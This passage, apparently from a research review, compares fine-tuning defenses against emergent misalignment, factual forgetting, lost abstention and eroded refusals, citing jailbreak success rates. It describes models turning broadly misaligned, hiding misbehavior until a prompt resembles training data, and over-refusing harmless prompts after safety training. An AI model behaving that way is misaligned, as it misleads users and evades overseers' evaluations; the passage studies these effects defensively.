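| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 26.8% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 22.0% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 51.3% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.7% |

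The KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, while LDIFS had almost no effect. The KL penalty also made answers more coherent, so incoherence doesn't explain the improvement. With legal data, incoherent answers fell from 22.7% to 2.3%. Results were similar for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, where the KL penalty lowered misalignment on legal data from 40.8% to 5.8%. Each figure comes from a single run. For the 7B model with the same legal data and penalty, misalignment was 2.21% in one result and 2.96% in another, a small difference compared with the starting rate of 25%.

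A bigger concern is that the KL penalty limits learning. It also reduced bad answers on the training subject by 31% to 62%, so the model had learned less from its data. Kaczér and colleagues tried several strengths of the penalty, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table shows the change relative to training with no defense.

| Training data | Learning kept, λ = 0.03 | Cut in general misalignment, λ = 0.03 | Learning kept, λ = 0.1 | Cut in general misalignment, λ = 0.1 |
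|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97% | 87% | 50% | 91% |
| Legal | 86% | 27% | 40% | 88% |
| Medical | 102% | 48% | 69% | 92% |
| Security | 90% | 47% | 39% | 92% |

With the weaker penalty, the model learned nearly as much as without a defense, and on the three advice datasets the protection shrank to between 27% and 48%. Much of the protection at λ = 0.1 may therefore come from reduced learning. But reduced learning doesn't explain all of it, because on medical data the weaker penalty removed about half of the emergent misalignment without reducing learning.

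The team also tested whether the penalty interferes with harmless training. In one task, they redefined the symbols of arithmetic, for example by swapping plus and times, so that 4 + 2 = 8. Ordinary training raised accuracy on three such versions to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training, while LDIFS didn't interfere with learning. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the model trained with the KL penalty scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% for the one trained without it.

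By the formula above, a penalty of 0.1 should let a target reach a probability of at least 0.91, even if the original model gave it a probability of zero. The total failure to learn suggests that the penalty was stronger in practice than its nominal weight, perhaps because of how the software averaged it over tokens. One pass over the data may also have been too short to overcome the penalty.

The KL penalty did not hinder learning on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary training and 44.6% with the penalty. Each answer appears in an accompanying passage, so the model can learn the task without contradicting anything to which the original model assigned a probability close to 1. Learning redefined arithmetic requires such contradictions. A penalty that keeps the model answering 6 to 4 + 2 is good for factual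 accuracy, but it would probably also make it hard for a customer to correct an outdated fact in the model.

The protection also may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), who found that misalignment spread to other subjects after very little further training without the penalty. They attribute this to broad misalignment being the easier solution, since it takes a smaller change to the weights. The penalty would then block that solution during training but leave it just as easy to learn afterward. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can apply the penalty throughout, but it can't control later training by someone who has the weights.

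### Why output penalties preserve facts

Neither the arithmetic nor the Faroese test measured whether the model forgot facts it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues did measure this, using a form of KL penalty called self-distillation, in which the reference is an earlier copy of the model in training:

L = L_task + λ τ² × average over tokens of KL( softmax(z_ref/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

z and z_ref are the scores that the current model and the reference give to each possible token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how much the leading candidates stand out. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, which makes the leaders stand out more.

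The reference copy was the model after one pass over facts it already knew, so it had learned the question format but no new facts. Using the model from before any fine-tuning as the reference slowed the learning of new facts and gave the worst accuracy on old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment on familiar and unfamiliar facts with this penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 without the penalty. They also tried several constraints on weights, each at its best setting.

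| Method | Held-out facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks weights toward zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 toward an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Reduced learning can't explain the protection here, because the model learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary training. The weight-based methods protected old facts well only by limiting how many new ones the model learned. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was at some disadvantage because only the developer has the pre-training data, so the team had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of familiar facts.

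Self-distillation helped even more with facts the model knew less firmly, where accuracy ended at about 58% instead of 43%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, held-out accuracy ended at about 95% with self-distillation, compared with 85% or 86% under ordinary training.

Kaplan and colleagues' account of memory may explain why penalizing changes to weights works differently from penalizing changes to outputs. Learning that the invented town of Bergadena is in Greece can change the weights as much as learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece. An L2 penalty is then the same for both, although only the first is likely to make the model place Milan in Greece too. The damage occurs in the scores of competing answers, which a KL penalty constrains directly.

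An experiment with 10,000 name-like places supports this explanation. When the team applied the penalty only to the reference model's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3. When they applied it to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points. The penalty evidently has to cover the likely answers.

PACT also covers a tiny part of the vocabulary, but it always protects the same refusal-related tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' list changes with the question, so it can cover any kind of answer.

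It is less clear how a penalty calculated on training questions protects an answer about Milan, which isn't among them. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the protection extends to Milan because the model represents it much like the places in the training data. Their training data also included thousands of familiar facts, and the penalty may have helped mainly by preserving the model's answers about those. Many customers' datasets would contain few such facts.

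The choice of reference could also create a tradeoff between safety and factual accuracy. Even one pass over harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and if a developer used a copy saved after that pass as the reference, the penalty would keep them weak. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so we don't know whether they had weakened in the reference copy.

### Freezing weights and training on real instructions

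Kaplan and colleagues also tried freezing parts of the model. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and seems to store many of the model's facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Familiar training facts correct | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
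| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training taught the model to answer questions in the right format and left its old facts nearly intact, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward blocks gave intermediate results, and held-out accuracy generally fell as the model learned more new facts. Freezing therefore protects facts by preventing the learning that disturbs them. This suits a customer who wants a new tone or format, but not one who wants to add knowledge. How much must be frozen also depends on the model. On the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the team had to train only one of the four kinds of attention matrix.

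To test whether these remedies work on realistic data, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the model had reliably answered correctly before this training. They also used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the model's answer with a reference answer for each of 200 instructions, and counted how often it chose the model's answer.

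| Training on Alpaca | Held-out facts correct | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Self-distillation improved the model's answers as much as ordinary training did and left the model more accurate on facts. The accuracy advantage is about 13 questions, so its size is uncertain. The preference scores are noisy too, since the untrained model's score varied from 37.8% to 39.8% between runs. Still, training on Alpaca can also erode refusals, so these models are well suited to testing whether self-distillation protects both safety and truthfulness. They could be tested on harmful requests without further training.

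### Keeping the ability to say "I don't know"

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning) to preserve abstention while a model learns new facts. In one of their examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct correctly responds that it doesn't know whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, a date after its training data ended. After ordinary LoRA training on unrelated contracts between invented companies, it answers "Ringo Starr's."

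The method starts from a bound on how much abstention can change:

|A(θ) − A(θ₀)| ≤ C × average of ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖

A is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions it can't answer, and h is its final-layer activation on such a question. The average on the right is taken over those same questions. C combines how strongly the output scores change with the activations and how strongly abstention changes with the scores. If C were 0.5, an average drift of 0.2 could lower abstention by at most 10 percentage points.

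The bound assumes that abstention changes smoothly with the output scores. It guarantees that the model still abstains if drift on unanswerable questions is small enough, but it doesn't imply that large drift is harmful, because activations could move far in directions that don't affect abstention.

SEAT limits drift by freezing a random 80% of the weights and adding a KL penalty on altered copies of the training examples, in which the developer replaces the subject with a made-up name. For example, if the customer's data include a question about the delivery address in a contract between two companies, the altered question names a company the model has never seen. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's response to the altered question close to the original model's, which would normally be that it doesn't know. Training can still change the response about the real subject.

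Shen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of three datasets: invented contracts, invented authors and news from 2025. They then asked the models 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport. Human raters counted a response as abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the question.

| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Contracts | Authors | News |
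|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, EWC | 1.6% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, EWC | 7.9% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SEAT | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

All these models learned their training data almost perfectly, so SEAT didn't preserve abstention by learning less. It also preserved abstention better than replaying examples of it during training. EWC did little to preserve abstention, even though Shen and colleagues had estimated each weight's importance from questions the original model couldn't answer, which should have favored abstention. A penalty on weights also did little to prevent factual forgetting.

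SEAT's success comes from both freezing weights and adding a KL penalty on outputs. On Llama trained on the contracts, the KL penalty alone kept abstention at 63.0%, and freezing alone kept it at 80.6%. Choosing which weights to freeze by their importance for abstention raised the freezing-only result to 90.5%, but with the KL penalty, the choice made almost no difference.

Freezing worked in Shen and colleagues' study even though the model learned the new facts, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' study it worked by keeping new facts out. The contracts dataset has only about 400 questions and answers, so a fifth of the weights may have been enough to learn them. The tests also differed, as Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts and Shen and colleagues tested abstention.

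The models trained with SEAT didn't decline everything, and their average score for recalling well-known facts was 99.1%. After the contracts training, Llama's TruthfulQA score rose from 48.0% to 49.4%, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, rose from 51.0% to 57.6%. But these results don't show that SEAT prevents factual forgetting, because there are no scores for a model trained on the same contracts without it. The contracts' company names, such as Wnzatj SAS, resemble Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers more than real names do, so this data might have caused little forgetting even without SEAT.

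### Which drift matters

The SEAT results suggest that limiting activation drift preserves abstention. LDIFS also penalizes activation drift directly, but it did not reduce emergent misalignment. The two findings are compatible if the methods limit drift on different inputs or to different degrees.

SEAT's bound concerns questions the model can't answer. When Shen and colleagues froze more of the weights, activations drifted less on unseen questions but still moved substantially on the training data. LDIFS penalizes movement on the training data, where some is needed for learning, and affects other prompts only indirectly. It could therefore fail to prevent the drift that causes misaligned answers to general questions.

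That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' study of what shapes emergent misalignment found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in fairly similar ways on training and evaluation prompts. A penalty that strongly limited the shift on one set of prompts should therefore have limited it on the other.

LDIFS more likely failed because it was too weak than because it restrained the model in the wrong place. Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, and general misalignment on legal data stayed between 25.3% and 26.9%. The model also learned the training subject about equally well at each strength. A penalty that restrained the model in the wrong place should have interfered with learning at some strength, so LDIFS appears to have restrained it very little anywhere. Confirming this would require measuring how far the model drifted under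 LDIFS and raising the penalty until it began to interfere with learning.

The direction in which activations move may matter as well as the distance. LDIFS penalizes all movement equally, even movement that doesn't affect what the model writes, much as L2 does with weights. Self-distillation doesn't penalize changes in activations, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places, it reduced activation drift on held-out places from about 11% to 5%. They observed the same level with random identifiers, which caused very little forgetting. Constraining the outputs apparently removed the harmful drift while leaving the drift needed to learn the task.

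### Whether output penalties protect refusals

The evidence on refusals is weaker. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning to a KL penalty and four other training objectives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data from four subjects and attacked it with five jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over several training lengths, with 95% confidence intervals.

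| Training data | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.5% ± 1.6 |
| Engineering | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.0% ± 1.7 |
| Legal reasoning | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.0% ± 1.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4% ± 1.7 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

These averages don't support Vennemeyer and colleagues' conclusion that the KL penalty slows the loss of safety as training gets longer. The penalty made no clear difference on three datasets, and the ASR was higher with it on mathematics.

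The KL penalty did seem to stabilize the model's persona. Ordinary training on mathematics raised the model's scores on a questionnaire about Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits after 400,000 tokens or more. With the penalty, the scores showed no statistically significant change at any training length. TruthfulQA scores stayed fairly stable under most of the objectives, so there was little decline for the penalty to prevent.

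If one persona mechanism also controlled refusals, keeping the persona stable should have helped against the jailbreaks. That it didn't is only weak evidence against such a mechanism, because the penalty's weight was 0.001, a hundredth of the one in Kaczér and colleagues' main experiments. Refusals may need a stronger penalty. The paper's formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift if the training software did the same. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the persona stayed stable.

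The choice of inputs may explain the poor results for refusals, and may partly explain those for LDIFS. A mathematics dataset contains no requests the model should refuse, so a penalty calculated on it affects refusals only indirectly. Yi and colleagues calculated SafeGrad's KL penalty on harmful requests with safe answers, and it did strengthen refusals. But in the PACT experiments, an ordinary KL penalty left the ASR high when calculated on a customer's partly harmful data, for which the original model is a poor reference.

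### Output penalties and the case for one cause

Penalties on outputs have the best record of the general constraints. They reduced emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments and factual forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues', and they helped preserve abstention in SEAT. But the three studies used different reference models, strengths and inputs, and none tested refusals, so it isn't known whether one setting could protect against all of these harms and still let the model learn its task. The strength that worked best against emergent misalignment also blocked a good deal of learning, and a penalty applied to harmless data may have little effect on refusals.

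Even if one setting protected against everything, that would be almost no evidence of a shared mechanism, because a KL penalty resists any change in the model's outputs. Self-distillation seems to preserve facts by limiting interference between similar names, and confusing Bergadena with Milan has no obvious connection to a villainous persona.

A more informative test would apply the penalty only to harmful requests while fine-tuning the model on new facts about name-like places. The penalty would then directly protect only the responses to those requests. If the model also forgot fewer facts than an undefended model that had learned the new ones equally well, the result would be much harder to explain without some link between refusal and factual memory. A second model, with the penalty applied to an equal number of harmless, unrelated requests, would show whether any output penalty has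 the same effect.

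## Defenses that mix safety data into the training set

Fine-tuning can erode behaviors that the customer's examples don't exercise, so the most direct remedy is to add examples that do. The developer can add examples of the model refusing harmful requests, giving ordinary good answers, or admitting that it doesn't know something. If examples of one of these behaviors also preserved the others, that would be strong evidence that the behaviors are linked.

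### Examples of refusing

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, an early demonstration of this approach, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three pre-trained models on 20,000 of Alpaca's ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples paired harmful questions from a public dataset with safe responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of which were refusals. LLaMA-7B's answers became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 made a substantial difference. These models had no trained refusals to lose, so the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusal but doesn't test whether they can preserve it.

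When its training set included 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA-7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, such as a question about killing weeds. Safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") also gave less protection against harmful instructions than the same examples rewritten as instructions.

The added refusals had almost no effect on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Across all amounts of safety data, LLaMA-7B scored between 76.9% and 77.3% on BoolQ, between 34.2% and 35.2% on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), and between 79.3% and 79.8% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). This comes close to a test of how refusal data affect factual accuracy, but it had little chance of showing that they protect it. Fine-tuning may not have lowered accuracy in the first place, and Bianchi and colleagues give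 no earlier scores for comparison. The benchmarks also have the model choose among fixed answers, so the scores wouldn't show whether it had begun to decline ordinary questions.

One of their safety tests does involve truthfulness. It consists of requests to defend dangerous falsehoods, such as explaining why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. Models trained on more safety examples complied less often. Refusing such a request also avoids a false statement, but the test does not measure whether the model answers harmless questions truthfully.

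### Alternating safety data with the customer's data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data instead of mixing them. Each cycle has a safety phase and a customer phase:

w̃ = argmin_w f(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

w_{t+1} = argmin_w h(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w̃‖²

Here f is the loss on the safety data, h is the loss on the customer's data, w_t is the weights at the start of the cycle, and w̃ is the weights after the safety phase. The terms with ρ keep each phase from moving the weights far from where the previous phase left them. By default, training takes 100 steps on safety data for every 900 on the customer's data.

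The table shows how much each part of the method contributes. The figures are averages for Llama-2-7B, trained to classify sentiment, with 0% to 30% of the training data harmful.

| Training | ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternating data, no drift limit | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Drift limit, no safety data | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

Most of Lisa's protection comes from its limit on how far the weights can drift. Used alone, this limit holds the weights near their starting point, which preserves more refusals but interferes with learning the task. In the full method, the reference point moves with every phase, so the model can learn more. Lisa is therefore at least as much a general constraint on weight changes as a data-mixing defense. Huang and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness, and even if Lisa did preserve it, the safety data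 might not be the reason.

### Ordinary good answers against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested added data in the same experiments as the KL penalty. They spread harmless requests and answers from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset, evenly through the customer's data. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to general questions after training with 5% extra data, or about 270 examples.

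| Training data | No defense | Random examples | Selected examples, refusals kept | Selected examples, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Reduced learning partly explains the KL penalty's protection, but it doesn't explain the protection here. After training on bad legal advice, the defended models still gave bad answers to 21% or 22% of legal questions, compared with 23% for the undefended model. They also learned the redefined arithmetic, which the KL penalty had kept models from learning.

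To select examples, the team looked for answers that an aligned model finds much more probable than a misaligned one does. The score of a candidate d is

s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)) / (L_aligned(d) + ε)

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer. L_mis is the same loss averaged over several models that the team deliberately misaligned using subjects other than the customer's. The small number ε keeps short, predictable answers from dominating the ranking. The losses below are invented, and ε is 0.1.

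| Candidate answer | L_aligned | L_mis | Score without ε | Score with ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to return a lost wallet | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A pancake recipe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The advice about the wallet ranks first because misaligned models assign it a much lower probability. Without ε, the one-word answer would have ranked first because of a tiny difference.

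Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. With medical data, 11.2% of answers were incoherent without a defense, 14.6% when the selection included refusals, and 10.6% when it excluded them. The team therefore dropped any example with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words.

Refusals were also less effective against misalignment itself. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, selecting examples with refusals kept in did worse than choosing them at random on three of the four datasets. With legal data, for example, it left 13.8% of answers misaligned, compared with 3.2% for random examples and 4.0% for selection without refusals. If emergent misalignment came from weakened refusals, examples of refusing should have been among the best remedies. However, some of these refusals may have been mistakes, because WildGuardMix's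 harmless portion consists of requests that a model should normally answer. Adding refusals of plainly harmful requests would be a fairer test.

The filter probably also removed many answers that admit ignorance, since those often begin with an apology too. The remaining data mostly teach general good conduct. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test whether these data also preserve abstention or refusals of harmful requests.

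Another version mixed in the original model's own answers to randomly chosen requests, and misalignment fell to 1.3% with legal data and 0.6% with security data. Training on its own earlier answers seems to be enough to keep the model from changing more broadly.

These defenses may not remove the tendency to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat, and the models seemed aligned until a prompt resembled the coding data. Kaczér and colleagues' models also kept giving bad advice on the subject they were trained on. The added examples may have taught the models to misbehave only in certain contexts, which tests with general questions could miss.

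### Correct examples from the same subject

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers on a single subject in training sets of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code answers were insecure, but for health advice, 25% incorrect answers were enough.

By comparison, mixing in 5% ordinary data, as Kaczér and colleagues did, looks much more effective. The two studies used different models and scoring, but the type of data may also explain the difference. Ordinary examples from other subjects don't contradict the bad advice; they only show that the model should behave differently elsewhere, which may be easy to learn. Correct health advice directly contradicts incorrect health advice, and the model has no clear cue for when to give which.

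Mixing in correct data can also hide a problem without preventing it. When just 5% of the data were incorrect, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero.

Good data from an unrelated subject can correct a model's broad misalignment, though it is less effective against a specific bad habit. Retraining a misaligned coding model on either secure code or correct health advice removed nearly all of its broad misalignment, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

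### Examples of admitting ignorance

A developer can try to preserve abstention by adding questions that the model should decline to answer. Shen and colleagues tested this as a baseline for SEAT, using real and invented questions on topics the original model had never encountered. They also tested R-tuning, an existing method that finds training questions the model is unsure about and adds an expression of uncertainty after each target answer. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions after learning new facts. Full fine-tuning without either method reduced abstention to zero in every case.

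| Model and method | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, replayed questions | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama3-8B, R-tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, replayed questions | 63.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-tuning | 5.2% | 18.9% | 6.8% |

R-tuning's examples give an answer before mentioning uncertainty, so they reward the model for answering, whereas the replayed examples show it declining to answer. This difference in content probably explains much of the gap, although replay also exposed the models to a wider range of questions. Replay still left many failures.

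In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems by rewarding their answers instead of giving them target answers to copy. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, so a model that didn't know the answer had nothing to lose by guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterward.

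The team then replaced 10% of the problems with versions that have no answer. In one, the task is to find the number someone erased from a run of consecutive whole numbers, but the start of the run is no longer given. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems. The table compares training with and without them.

| Model | Declined unanswerable word problems: without | With | Declined unanswerable factual questions: without | With |
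|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The added unanswerable problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on word problems far above its original 30%. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%. Most models lost a little mathematical accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on school problems, and losses on one competition test reached 10 points.

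The effect on factual questions suggests that abstention learned in mathematics can carry over to other subjects. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The training prompts also told the models to say this if they didn't know the answer, which few ordinary users would do. Testing the same models on facts they knew before training would show whether they had learned to recognize what they don't know or just to decline more often.

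### Training answers that match the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues change the training answers themselves, so that fine-tuning doesn't reward claims the model has no basis for. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. Another model breaks each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The model that will be fine-tuned answers each question twice.
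3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one.
4. The other model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

The team compared this with UNIT-cut, an earlier method that removes claims that the model assigns a low probability. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 instructions and asked for biographies of 500 people. The table shows how many claims the evidence supported. The numbers of unsupported claims are approximate and are calculated from the supported share.

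| Training answers | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and kept nearly all the true ones, without making the model abstain more. Recall Rewrite removed many more false claims, but the model declined to write half the biographies and made only half as many true claims. Choosing data by what the model knows can therefore improve factual accuracy, abstention or both, depending on the method.

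The extra abstention was not very selective. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined 79% of the questions that testers had made unanswerable by inserting made-up things, up from 51%. The published precision scores imply that it also declined about 47% of answerable questions, up from about 24%. The TruthfulQA MC2 score changed little, from 54.4% with the original answers to 52.6% with UNIT-cut and 55.5% with Recall Rewrite, so a large drop in false claims need not improve resistance to misconceptions.

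The number of abstention examples also does not reliably predict how often a model will abstain. The models that the team trained on unfamiliar claims almost stopped abstaining, even though about 15% of their training data consisted of abstention examples. Adding abstention data may therefore have little effect if the customer's own examples strongly reward guessing.

### Whether protection follows the content of the data

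So far, the data mixed into training have mostly protected the behavior they demonstrate. Examples of refusals taught models to refuse, ordinary good answers prevented broad misconduct, and unanswerable questions taught models to abstain. But each study mainly tested the behavior its data were meant to protect, so some of this pattern reflects the researchers' choice of tests.

Comparing how the same kind of data affects different behaviors is more informative, though few results allow it. Ordinary instructions worked well against emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but ordinary instructions from Alpaca weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in Qi and colleagues' work. Adding refusals to the training data made LLaMA-7B safer but did comparatively little against emergent misalignment in Qwen. Each type of data seems to work better against one harm than the other, which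 suggests that the two harms don't depend on a single mechanism.

However, this comparison combines different models and datasets, and a shared mechanism might still explain the results. Ordinary data might pull every model toward the same middling level of alignment, improving a model being damaged by bad advice and worsening one whose refusals are intact. Testing Kaczér and colleagues' defended models on harmful requests would help decide between these explanations. If one mechanism controls both harms, adding ordinary examples should have preserved refusals as well as good conduct, but if the harms are separate, refusals could have weakened as much as in models trained without those examples.

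As another test, researchers could add abstention data, in the form of unanswerable questions, to a customer's harmless dataset and measure the attack success rate. If the model gave fewer unsafe answers without refusing more harmless requests, that would suggest that abstaining and refusing have something in common, but it would not explain factual forgetting.
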